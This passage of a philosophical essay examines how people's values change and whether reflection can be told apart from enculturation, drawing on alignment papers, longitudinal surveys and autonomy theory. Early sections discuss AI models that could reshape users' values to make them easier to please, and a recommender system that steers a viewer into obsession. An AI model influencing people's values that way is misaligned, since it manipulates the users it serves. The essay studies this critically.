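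Inaction seems right for Bob, but only because of the details of his story. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers could make the influence seem desirable. For example, suppose Luca takes Bob's place and the AI tells him about the town across the valley. At first he hates hearing that his family's customs are unnecessary, and would want the AI never to mention the subject. Once he has changed his mind, he is glad it did. As before, real-time reward favors telling him and ParetoUD rules it out, but this time most readers will side with real-time reward. So the right choice of objective depends on which influence is legitimate as well as on the mathematical structure. Legitimacy is Ammann's question, and ParetoUD was supposed to avoid it.

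Asking what the person would prefer with full information may settle some of these cases, but not all. It could help with Bob, who would probably lose interest in conspiracy theories if he knew they were false. It doesn't help with Derek, who knows from the start that poetry won't make him happy and wants to write it anyway. Later he is miserable but still remembers how much he wanted to write it, so neither the earlier nor the later Derek is missing a fact that the other has.

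Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also think it is unclear what it means to align an AI with somebody's preferences when these change or conflict. They suggest aligning a general-purpose assistant with an ideal of what a good assistant does, which everyone with a stake would have to negotiate. This is a sensible way to rule out converting Bob just to make him easier to please. People seem to do something similar with teachers and doctors, whom they expect to change them in some ways but not others. But ideals of this kind also come from people's current values, and people in Huck's town thought a good neighbour returned runaway slaves.

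### A society that follows its own past

The trouble with initial values could also affect a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a space with many dimensions. Another point, E, represents the values that would bring the most utility under current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. People's values shift at random, but they also move towards their neighbours' values and, as people learn from experience, towards E. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls her current values towards it.

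For a single user with values V and an assistant whose picture of them is M, leaving out the random shifts, the equations are:

$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot{M} = \lambda(V - M)$$

Here $w$ is how fast she learns from experience and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its model of her. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but in practice it measures how strongly the assistant influences her, not how well it serves her.

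If E moves at a constant speed, the user eventually follows it at a fixed distance:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w} \times \text{speed of } E$$

With the paper's default settings ($\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both 0.1, $w$ 0.05, and a speed of 0.002 per step), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without any influence from the assistant. Stronger influence always increases the lag, while an assistant that updates faster reduces it.

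Tomašev and colleagues call the danger value lock-in, although in these equations values fall behind but never freeze. In one simulation, E jumped suddenly, and a strongly influenced population ($\alpha = 0.5$) was still far from it when the run ended 120 steps later, whereas a weakly influenced one ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly. Under the single-user equations with the default settings, the gap shrinks by about two thirds in roughly 130 steps when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 46 when $\alpha = 0.1$. The strongly influenced population would therefore probably have caught up in a longer run, but if a step is a year, closing two thirds of the gap would take roughly 130 years.

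The slowdown can also affect institutions. If E moves partly towards what people already value, as laws and customs tend to, people who lag behind slow E down as well. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

They relate their result to Pettigrew's rule, since an assistant that learns only from the past gives all the weight to a person's past selves and none to her future ones. But the result also follows fairly directly from the assumption that the assistant only pulls people towards their past. An assistant that told Luca about the town across the valley would pull him the other way, and the model has no term for such a pull.

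Their remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant weakens its influence when its user's values are far from E and restores it once they have caught up. The assistant therefore has to know where E is. E is given in the model, but the woman with the pills had no such reference point. E is also only the set of values that is most rewarding under current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claims, and that resisting what a society is doing may at times be a moral necessity. In Huck's town, the values that made life easiest for a white boy included respect for slave property. Huck's sympathy for Jim would put him further from E, and an adaptive assistant would respond by weakening its influence so that his values could move towards his neighbours'.

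## How people's values actually change

Nobody in the model by Tomašev and colleagues changes their mind because of an argument, and Luca, who did, is fictional. Psychologists and sociologists have measured how much real people's values change, and a few have tested whether reasons contribute to those changes.

Psychologists usually measure values by asking people how important various things are to them. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin therefore define value change as a change in how a person rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, even if it lasts only a few minutes. Ammann's stricter definition requires the change to show up in practical reasoning and behaviour. Questionnaires also miss some changes, because they can't record a new value that isn't on the list.

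### An automatic route and an effortful one

Bardi and Goodwin think values resist change by default. People tend to forget events that don't fit how they already see things, or reinterpret them to fit. They also rarely think about their values, so they have few chances to doubt them. Something in their surroundings has to start the change, and it can do so in two ways.

On the automatic route, a cue brings a value to mind without the person noticing. Bardi and Goodwin imagine a woman who has just moved from a culture that puts the group first to one that puts the individual first. Her flatmate invites her to a spa. Because the invitation is in the local language, she thinks of pleasure, which she associates with the new culture, and not of the cost. One invitation makes no lasting difference, but if she hears the language every day for years, pleasure may come to matter more to her without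 her deciding that it should.

On the effortful route, something makes a person consider whether a value deserves the importance they give it. The psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson found that people changed their ratings of their values after writing down reasons for them, except for values they could already defend with arguments. Many people seem to hold values that they have never had to defend. The routes can also combine, because a cue that is strong or frequent enough may make a person notice the value and start thinking about it.

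The first change usually fades by either route. It lasts if similar cues or challenges keep coming, or occasionally if a single challenge leads to a lot of thought. Bardi and Goodwin list five things that can start value change.

| What starts the change | Route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Priming (a cue calls a value to mind) | Automatic | Bilingual managers in Hong Kong put individualistic values higher if they answered a questionnaire in English than if they answered in Chinese |
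| Adapting to new circumstances | Both | Employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed in outlook ten years later |
| Identifying with a group | Both | New employees' values changed as they spent time with mentors at work |
| Keeping a consistent picture of oneself | Both | People changed their ranking of values after hearing that it made them look selfish |
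| Direct persuasion | Effortful | People often resist it, and it works best on values they hold weakly or already think important |

When people adapt to their circumstances, they mostly come to care less about what they cannot have and more about what their surroundings reward. Security is an exception, since people who feel unsafe value it more. Finnish school and university students rated security higher after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than similar students had before the attacks.

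Only the last row is anything like an argument, and Bardi and Goodwin believe that direct persuasion does not cause most value change. Even the effortful route can involve rather poor reasoning. The experiments on consistency go back to the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who had people rank their values and then gave them an unflattering interpretation of the ranking. How much their values changed did not depend on whether they thought the information was valid or accepted the interpretation. They had thought about their values, but they seem to have been relieving discomfort more than weighing a criticism.

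### Following the same people for years

Much of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted values into ten broad kinds, including security, tradition, achievement, power, benevolence (care for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everybody). Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

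A group's values can change in two ways. If everyone in a class comes to value achievement one point more, the average rises but the students stay in the same order. If half go up and half go down, the average may stay the same while the order changes. Researchers usually measure the stability of the order by correlating people's scores at two times. Bardi and Goodwin warn that a low correlation may only mean the questionnaire is imprecise. The standard questionnaire measures universalism more reliably than tradition, so how much people value tradition can look less stable even if it isn't.

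A group's average values can change quite quickly. Over one school year, a sample of German adolescents came to value power and achievement more, and benevolence and universalism less. In two studies that followed management students in India for about two years, the students came to care more about success and status and less about other people's welfare. By contrast, Bardi and Goodwin count a twenty-year study of gifted adolescents among those that found minimal change.

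The best evidence on causes comes from a two-year study of the general population in Australia by Bardi and three colleagues. People who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more. Age had a smaller effect, which was only marginally significant. This supports the idea that people adapt their values to their lives, but values may also affect which events people go through, because people who value novelty are more likely to move house or change jobs.

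Four long-term studies in three Western countries also found that values changed in the pattern of Schwartz's circle. When one value became more important, its neighbours on the circle tended to rise with it and its opposites to fall. People may have been adjusting their values to fit together, as a defender of reflective equilibrium might hope, but circumstances could produce the same pattern. For example, a promotion could reward someone for ambition and leave them less time for their friends.

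### Lasting change and passing change

Someone who gives one answer in 2006 and another in 2008 may have changed her mind, or she may have been in an odd mood on one of the two days. Two interviews are not enough to tell which, but a third can help. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) looked at 183 measures of opinions and habits, on subjects from abortion to churchgoing, using data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three groups of people three times each, with each group's interviews spread over four years.

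Researchers have compared two models of how people answer survey questions about their values. In the active updating model, a person starts from her last answer and changes it if something has happened since, and the change lasts until something else happens. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency, and her answers scatter around it. Suppose she answers a question with 2 on a five-point scale, and two years later with 4. If she is updating, the best guess about her third answer is 4. If she has a settled disposition, the best guess is 3, the average of the two, because her first answer is as informative as her second.

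Kiley and Vaisey combined the two models in one equation:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\beta\, y_1$$

Here $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's three answers and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number $\beta$ measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and $\varphi$ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second. If everyone has a settled disposition, $\varphi$ is 0.5. It rises towards 1 as more of the change in people's answers lasts.

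For most of the 183 measures, $\varphi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of them, about 40%, fixing $\varphi$ at 0.5 gave the better model, so there was no evidence of any lasting change. The other 108 showed some, but usually very little. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first interview and the second. If nobody had really changed their mind, about half of these, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that there is evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

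That count is probably a little low. If everyone who had really changed kept the new answer, and the rest were as likely to keep it as to go back, 37 real changes would produce the 147. That is still under 2%. By Kiley and Vaisey's own count, less than 1% of people showed lasting change on most of the measures, and no more than 5% did on any of them.

Changes lasted more often when something outside the person helped to maintain them. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who changes party may have to register with the new one. Confidence in the executive branch of government had the highest $\varphi$, but mainly because there was a new president, so people were judging a different administration. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when many leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Views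 on legalising marijuana also shifted in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that shift mainly to younger people replacing older ones.

A few lasting changes had no such explanation. One was about whether children should obey or think for themselves, so some real people do resemble the woman who stopped prizing obedience at thirty. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may change people's minds about such questions.

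The researchers expected younger adults to change more, and on 14 measures younger adults clearly did. For instance, people over 30 showed no lasting change in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, or thought others could be trusted. On eight measures, however, older people changed more. One was about whether ageing parents should live with their children, which perhaps few people think about at twenty.

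### Early upbringing and the replacement of generations

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. If most adults have settled dispositions, a society's opinions change mainly because older people die and younger people with different views take their place, rather than because many people change their minds. Kiley and Vaisey think most of the opinions they studied change this way.

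If so, most of the standards a person uses at fifty were already in place when she was a young adult. That supports the original argument's claim that our standards come from upbringing, and leaves less room for adults to change them by reflecting. But the survey included nobody under 18, and adolescents can reflect too. Luca could have been sixteen when he gave up the honour rule. A stable answer also doesn't mean that nobody has examined it. A woman who reconsiders her view of abortion every year and always keeps it would give the same answers as one who has never thought about it.

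The method also has limitations. People misread questions and tick the wrong box, which pushes $\varphi$ towards 0.5 and makes lasting change harder to detect. If everyone moved in the same direction by the same amount, $\alpha$ would absorb the shift and $\varphi$ would not reflect it. Most of the questions are about opinions, which can change with a person's beliefs while her values stay the same.

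*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the evidence for stability comes from surveys that followed people for only a few years, while a growing number of longer studies find that people change after major life transitions. It proposes a model that allows for both early imprinting and later adaptation. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces the disagreement to researchers comparing the models by asking whether people change rather than how much.

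Small rates of change add up. If one person in a hundred made a lasting change every two years on each of the 108 measures that showed any lasting change, the average person would make about one such change every two years, or about twenty over forty years of adult life. This is a rough illustration, and the changes would not be spread evenly. An adult could therefore keep nearly all her opinions from one interview to the next and still be noticeably different at sixty from how she was at twenty.

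### The same moral choice on different days

Even within two weeks, people do not always give the same answer to a moral question. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life the patient would gain, their time spent waiting, their number of dependent children and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave usable answers in at least three sessions.

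On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient. In one of the harder pairs, the first patient had waited nine years, had no convictions and two dependent children, and would gain ten years of life. The second had waited seven years, had two convictions and four dependent children, and would gain fifteen years. A person who thinks these two almost equally deserving could choose differently on different days without any change in her values.

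People who took longer over their choices were, if anything, slightly less consistent, but the extra thinking may not have been the cause. A hard choice could easily make someone both slow and inconsistent.

To find out whether people's general way of choosing had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They checked how often a person's models predicted the same choice for new pairs of patients. The predictions matched slightly less often the longer the time between sessions (correlation −0.12). Inattention alone would not explain this, since a distracted person should be about as inconsistent after two days as after ten. So a small part of the change probably lasted for at least a few days.

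Relative to the group, 147 participants were stable in both their answers and their fitted models, 153 were unstable in both, and the rest were stable in only one. Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, and to put more weight on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have tired of comparing eight features sixty times in a row and found a shortcut.

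Keswani and colleagues say that people's choices alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. They think the distinction matters because an AI system that learns people's moral preferences from such choices should arguably follow a change that came from reflection and ignore one that came from fatigue. They also note that their participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and that larger changes may take longer than two weeks. They suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices in future studies.

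### Reasons for answers people never gave

Asking people for their reasons has its own difficulties. In 2012 the Swedish researchers Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg published a survey of moral opinions in which they secretly reversed some of the statements people had rated. The 160 participants rated how far they agreed with each statement on a clipboard. When they turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board and uncovered statements that said the opposite, while the ratings stayed the same. Someone who had agreed that an act could be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now appeared to have agreed that such an act could not be permissible.

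The researchers then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

This shows that people can sincerely defend a moral opinion with reasons that played no part in forming it. So if somebody in the kidney study had said her choices changed because she now saw how important waiting times were, her explanation would be weak evidence that this was the cause. The result also counts against the LessWrong commenter's rule that a value is safe once its owner has reflected on it, because someone who had just defended a reversed answer would presumably say that she had reflected on it. It does not show that the participants' values had changed. Some may have had no firm view, others may have doubted their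 memory or not wanted to object, and nearly a third noticed both reversals.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

A better way to find out whether an argument changes people is to give it to some of them and not to others. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, did this in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some students read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, and the rest read one by Peter Singer in favour of giving to charity. Each student then discussed the article for 50 minutes in a small group led by a teaching assistant, and could also watch a film on the topic.

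Two of the three philosophers, Cokelet and Singer, expected the students who read about meat to buy less of it. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable difference, partly because he had found that professional ethicists behave no better than other people of similar background.

About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff that excluded most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Hardly anybody became a vegetarian, so the drop came mostly from students buying meat somewhat less often. The effect showed no sign of fading over the following weeks.

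This is a remarkable result for a short article and one discussion, but the study has weaknesses. The researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random, and most students did not pay in a way that left usable receipts. The researchers also gave every student a $10 voucher for one restaurant, but only a third used it, and just 10% of the voucher users in each group chose a meal without meat.

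*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, reports that a separate 2020 study by Jalil and colleagues also found that students bought less meat after a lesson of this kind. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors then ran a new study with 730 students. All of them read and discussed Rachels's article, and half also saw a film with footage from factory farms.

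It is much less clear that the argument caused the change. Vegetarians led all of the first study's discussions about meat, and some told their students that they were vegetarian. In the group that agreed least with Rachels, 27% thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, about the same as among students who had not read him. In the group that agreed most, 59% did. In the later study, students could promise anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a summary of that study by a research group that supports animal advocates, reports that 39% promised overall, ranging from none in one discussion group to 81% in another. The teaching assistants thought social pressure was a likely reason.

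Everyone read the same article, so the article alone cannot explain such large differences. But some teachers explain arguments better than others, and a student may take an argument more seriously after seeing that someone she respects lives by it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues acknowledge that their first study could not separate the effects of argument from those of emotion or social influence.

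It is also unclear whether the students bought less meat because they had changed their minds about it. Those who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical bought only slightly less meat than the others (correlation −0.13). Some students may already have thought it was wrong and now made a plan to act on that belief. Others may just have lost their appetite for ham.

The charity group's results are some reason for caution about ethics classes generally. These students read that they ought to give up luxuries to save lives, and afterward they were less inclined to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries than the students who had read about meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the article may have annoyed the students. It may instead have given them a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up, which would also be a kind of learning.

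Finally, much of what the meat group learned may have been factual. Rachels argues that meat production causes a great deal of suffering and that enjoying the taste is not a good enough reason for it. A student who had always cared about animal suffering could have stopped buying ham after learning how pigs live, without her values changing.

### Causes are easier to measure than improvements

The evidence that new circumstances and new companions change people's values is stronger than the evidence that arguments do. Arguments can apparently make a difference, at least when someone sympathetic presents them to a small group of young people whose opinions are not yet firm. No experiment here separates the effect of an argument from the effect of the person making it.

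Even a perfect experiment on what causes values to change would not show whether a change was for the better. The Indian management students came to care more about success and less about other people. Their professors might say they had become realistic, while their grandmothers might say they had become selfish, and both could accept all of the study's data. Other measurable features do not help much. A change can last for decades, take a great deal of conscious effort, and make a person's values more consistent, as it would if the Mafioso's nephew made himself into a man of honour.

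Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that the typical North American ought to eat less factory-farmed meat, so good reflection should move students that way if it moved them at all. That is a reasonable way to choose a topic, but the standard for which direction is better comes from the philosophers' considered judgements, not from the students' receipts. If the students had read a clever defence of factory farming and the share of their purchases with meat had risen by seven points, the experiment would have found an effect of the same size.

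## Tests for separating moral reflection from enculturation

Schwitzgebel and colleagues could rely on philosophers' agreement about factory farming to say which direction of change was better. Where people disagree about the direction, it would help to be able to tell reflection from enculturation by how the change came about. The LessWrong post has two cases for trying out any such test. Abdul grew up in an extremist village in Pakistan, and on reflection he is against honour killing. Bruce grew up in England, and on reflection he is in favour of it. The question in the post is what one should say to each of them.

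Most people would like to say that Abdul has reasoned his way out of his upbringing and that Bruce has made a mistake somewhere. For this to be more than their own view of honour killing, they have to find a difference in how the two men reached their views. The post describes each man in only one sentence, so suppose that both know the same facts, that each thought about the question for a year, and that nobody pressured either of them. Abdul came to think that a family's good name is never worth a life, and Bruce came to think that it sometimes is.

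Ammann uses milder cases, in which three people come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens closely for several weeks until he loves jazz as much as the friend who took him. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and instils it in its members through coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system keeps showing them videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed.

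All three end up with the same value, yet most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to what happened to Daniel. Ammann concludes that the difference is in how their values changed. She calls a value change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the resulting value.

It is harder to say what makes a process acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten a person's ability to govern herself, but disagree about why. Several of the tests below come from that debate, and others come from work on the meaning of "good" and on legitimate government.

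### Exposure to the facts

Richard Brandt proposed testing desires against the facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy and described as value-free. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes how a person draws on logic, current science and other publicly available evidence, and pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. On Brandt's account, a desire is rational if she would still have it afterwards.

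One of Brandt's categories of mistaken desire concerns enculturation. Adults can make a child want or dread something by how they react to it, even if experiencing it would never have had that effect. Brandt considered such desires artificial. For example, a boy who has often heard his parents sneer at manual work may dread becoming a plumber, and a few weeks with a contented plumber may cure him. The test handles this case well because the boy's dread came from his parents' reactions rather than from experience of plumbing.

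But repetition and vividness can wear away good attitudes too. A nurse who repeatedly pictures her patients' pain may gradually feel less about it, and Brandt would then have to call her compassion irrational. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, his procedure confuses conditioning with deliberation, and at best separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. Brandt can reply that he counts only information with a specific effect on particular desires. That excludes gloomy thoughts that make a person lose interest in everything, but it doesn't exclude the nurse's case, because her numbness is as specific as the boy's dread.

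Abdul and Bruce already know the facts, so both pass. The category of artificial desires doesn't separate them either. Abdul learned to approve of honour killing from his neighbours' reactions, and Bruce learned to abhor it from people who had probably never seen one. Seeing a killing might have horrified Bruce anyway, but some of Abdul's neighbours have seen one and still approve. Elsa may also pass, because if she now enjoys the music, she could go on enjoying it however much she learned about the cult.

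### Values that bypass a person's judgement

The philosopher Alfred Mele considers how a person acquired a value. Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* retells his case of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely long hours because she loves philosophy above everything else, while Beth wants a more rounded life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has someone secretly alter Beth's brain until her values match Ann's. Afterward, only Ann seems to be living by her own values.

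Mele's explanation is that Beth's new values are compelled, in a special sense with four conditions:

1. She acquired the value through an outside process that bypassed her capacity to reflect and judge.
2. She cannot get rid of it or weaken it, barring some extraordinary event.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.
4. She has no other values, now or earlier, that would support it, except ones that are themselves compelled.

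Elsa fails this test if she can no longer stop loving jazz. Finley passes, since they could presumably stop watching the videos and lose interest.

Killmister's counterexample is Julie, whose older partner remarks that he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. She thinks it over and leaves him. Suppose she acts on a conviction that a woman's worth does not depend on her looks, which her parents instilled before she could assess it and which she could not now give up. Julie seems very independent, but she meets the first three of Mele's conditions for compulsion. She has since examined the conviction and found it reasonable, which should exempt her under the fourth. But she examined it using her respect for reasons and evidence, which her parents also instilled and which she also can't give up, so by Mele's conditions that respect is compelled too.

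A narrower condition avoids this problem. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers a person who is responsible for long-standing values that rule out even wanting to do a certain thing. If manipulators suddenly and radically reverse those values without her consent, she isn't responsible for doing that thing afterwards. One of his examples is a woman who worked hard to become exceptionally kind and wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer. Julie has no such history, so the condition doesn't apply to her. But it doesn't apply to most enculturation either, which is gradual and seldom reverses existing values. It doesn't even apply to Elsa, unless the cult overturned values she had long lived by.

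Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, denies that a person's history matters in this way. In another of Mele's cases, manipulators turn a woman called Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderous cult leader Charles Manson. If she then injures somebody out of malice, Talbert thinks it reasonable to blame her, because she has shown ill will, wherever it came from. He may be right about blame, but we can blame Beth for what she now wants and still deny that she learned anything on the night she came to want it. Someone wondering whether to trust a change in her own values mainly needs to know whether she learned something when they changed.

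### Learning where a value came from

John Christman's test asks how a person would feel about a desire if she knew how it had arisen. Frankfurt had asked whether she wants to have the desire. Killmister illustrates Christman's test with a craving for cheesecake implanted by a hypnotist. If learning of the hypnosis would make the person feel alienated from the craving, then by this test it is not autonomous.

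Elsa's love of jazz could pass or fail this test. It would fail if she learned what the drugs were for and could no longer bear to listen to jazz. But a thorough cult would also have taught her to be grateful for its methods, and her love of jazz would then pass.

Killmister thinks that critics overstate this problem. A cult rarely supplies all of a member's values, so Elsa can examine her gratitude using her views on honesty or on drugging people. If the cult had supplied all her values, anyone who insisted that the real Elsa would object would have to assume a self that existed before all socialisation, and most of Christman's critics don't believe in one. Christman also requires that the person's reflection not be inhibited by factors such as uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs or the lack of a minimal education. Elsa's reflection would probably fail this requirement, though Killmister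 complains that Christman never says what counts as manipulation.

Killmister therefore proposes a stricter test. The person must positively endorse keeping the value, and would still have to endorse keeping it if she knew both its history and the relevant facts about the world. For a hypnotised person, the relevant facts include the hypnotist's motives and how people have used hypnosis to manipulate others. For Elsa, they include who profits from her gratitude.

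Both versions can also reject a value that seems sound. Suppose a woman learns that her father, whom she despises, drilled her in generosity to impress the neighbours. She may feel alienated from her generosity for years, although nothing was wrong with it. A defender can answer that her generosity is now less her own but just as good. That seems right, but then the test detects whether a value is a person's own, not whether she learned something in acquiring it. Abdul and Bruce both pass the test, since each knows how he reached his view and is proud of it.

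### Whether the process would have instilled anything

A process looks suspicious if it could have instilled any value equally well, including the opposite one. Elsa's cult could have used the same drugs to instil a love of bluegrass or a hatred of music. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) bases autonomy on responsiveness to genuine reasons and values, which suggests why this matters. A process that could have instilled any value was not responding to anything good about the one it did instil.

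Killmister repeats a story from Albert Moll's book on hypnotism that shows how this can happen unnoticed. Moll told a hypnotised man that when he woke he was to wrap a flowerpot in a cloth, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, and when asked why, he said that the plant had seemed cold, that the sofa was near the fire, and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea. If Moll had chosen a different object, the man would probably have found reasons for that too.

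Finley does badly on this test, because the recommender system would have recommended gardening just as heavily if that had kept Finley watching. Daniel does better, because weeks of attentive listening would probably not have made him love the sound of a dishwasher, though people tend to grow fonder of what they hear often.

The test seems too strict about trust. A girl of four believes nearly everything her mother tells her, including that hitting hurts other children, and she would have believed the opposite just as readily. The best reply is to apply the test to everyone who passed the belief on. The mother has seen children cry, so she would not have taught the opposite. But parents in Abdul's village could say that they also teach what they learned from experience. To check this, we would have to ask whether they would have taught something else if they had good reason to, which requires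 a view about what the good reasons are.

In other cases, the test is too lenient. It passes the novel that Ruth regards as brainwashing, since that novel can only produce egoists.

It can also be unclear what counts as the process. Abdul and Bruce each spent a year thinking about family honour and reached opposite conclusions. If the process is a year of thought, it can lead to either view, so both men fail the test. If the process is the particular series of considerations that convinced each man, neither series would have led to the opposite view, so both pass.

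### The ability to change course

Ammann proposes that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how far the person determines the process herself, and on whether she can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel had a hunch that jazz was worth loving, acted on it, and could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first cult meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology to keep control of what happened to her. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous. Finley did not set out to like jazz, and the system may have made it hard to stop watching, but nothing coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa.

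People can lose this ability without anybody manipulating them. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, Ammann gives the example of a school that sums up its students' education in a grade average. The students can come to attend more to what the average measures and less to curiosity or wisdom, so they have fewer chances to notice that the average leaves out things they care about. They could change course at any time, but fewer and fewer things prompt them to.

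One commenter objected that some acceptable changes are like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. A man might enter a clinic for a month to overcome an addiction, on condition that the staff ignore any pleas to leave. Ammann sees the appeal of such cases but accepts that her standard will sometimes forbid a change for the better, because she thinks the alternatives risk much worse. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. That risk is a convincing reason not to press the button on everyone's behalf, but it seems less relevant to the man in the clinic, who affects only himself and chose in advance not to be able to leave.

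The Mafioso's nephew also passes Ammann's test, provided he could have given up at any point. This isn't a counterexample, because she separates whether a change was legitimate from whether it was good. But it limits what people can use the test for, since Abdul's change and Bruce's are equally legitimate by her standard.

### Acceptance that power has produced

Bernard Williams proposed a test for a narrower class of beliefs, those that justify somebody's power over others. Under this test, which he calls the critical theory principle (*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005), people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. Williams thought the principle sound but hard to apply, because one has to decide what "produced by" should cover. He considered the acceptance of racial or sexual hierarchy by the people at the bottom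 an easy case.

Suppose Abdul has a sister who accepts that the men of her family may kill her if she disgraces them. Those men taught her this belief, which justifies their power over her, and would have punished her for doubting it. Her acceptance clearly fails the test.

Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, traces the principle to Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*. Williams describes people who learn from instructors that their society is just, and who trust the instructors because of the position the instructors hold in that society. When these people ask whether they can assess the instructors independently, the case for the system begins to look circular.

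A girl at a compulsory state school might also learn that courts protect people who cannot protect themselves. The state produced her belief, and the belief justifies the state's power, but it could well be true. Williams can answer that acceptance is undermined only when somebody's power is the sole reason for it. If the girl later sees a court protect her neighbour, she has another reason to believe it. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes the test as the question of whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force.

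Aytac raises a different problem. Some people accept a government because they identify with its rulers, and they may identify with them because of how the rulers treat a third group. The government's power has then produced their acceptance without coercing them. Aytac concludes that the principle detects a fault in reasoning, which does not always coincide with domination. This is a problem for Williams's theory of the state, but less of one for anyone trying to tell learning from enculturation, because they are looking for faults in reasoning.

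The test doesn't apply to a love of jazz, which justifies nobody's power, but it would apply to Elsa's belief that the cult's leaders deserve her obedience. Abdul passes because his new view takes power away from the people who raised him. But Bruce also passes, because no family that kills its daughters ever had power over him, so such power did less to shape his approval of the custom than it did for almost anyone in Abdul's village.

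### The verdicts compared

The table gives the most plausible verdict on each change, with Abdul's and Bruce's histories filled in as above.

| Test | Abdul | Bruce | Daniel | Elsa | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt: the value survives the facts | Passes | Passes | Passes | May pass | Passes |
| Mele: nothing bypassed the person's judgement and left a value she can't shed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails, if she can't shed it | Passes |
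| Christman: no alienation on learning the history | Passes | Passes | Passes | Depends on how thorough the cult was | Probably passes |
| Content-independence: the process would not have instilled just anything | Depends on what the process is | Depends on what the process is | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
| Ammann: the person directs the change and can alter its course | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | In between |
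| Williams: the power it justifies did not produce it | Passes | Passes | Does not apply | Does not apply to jazz | Does not apply |

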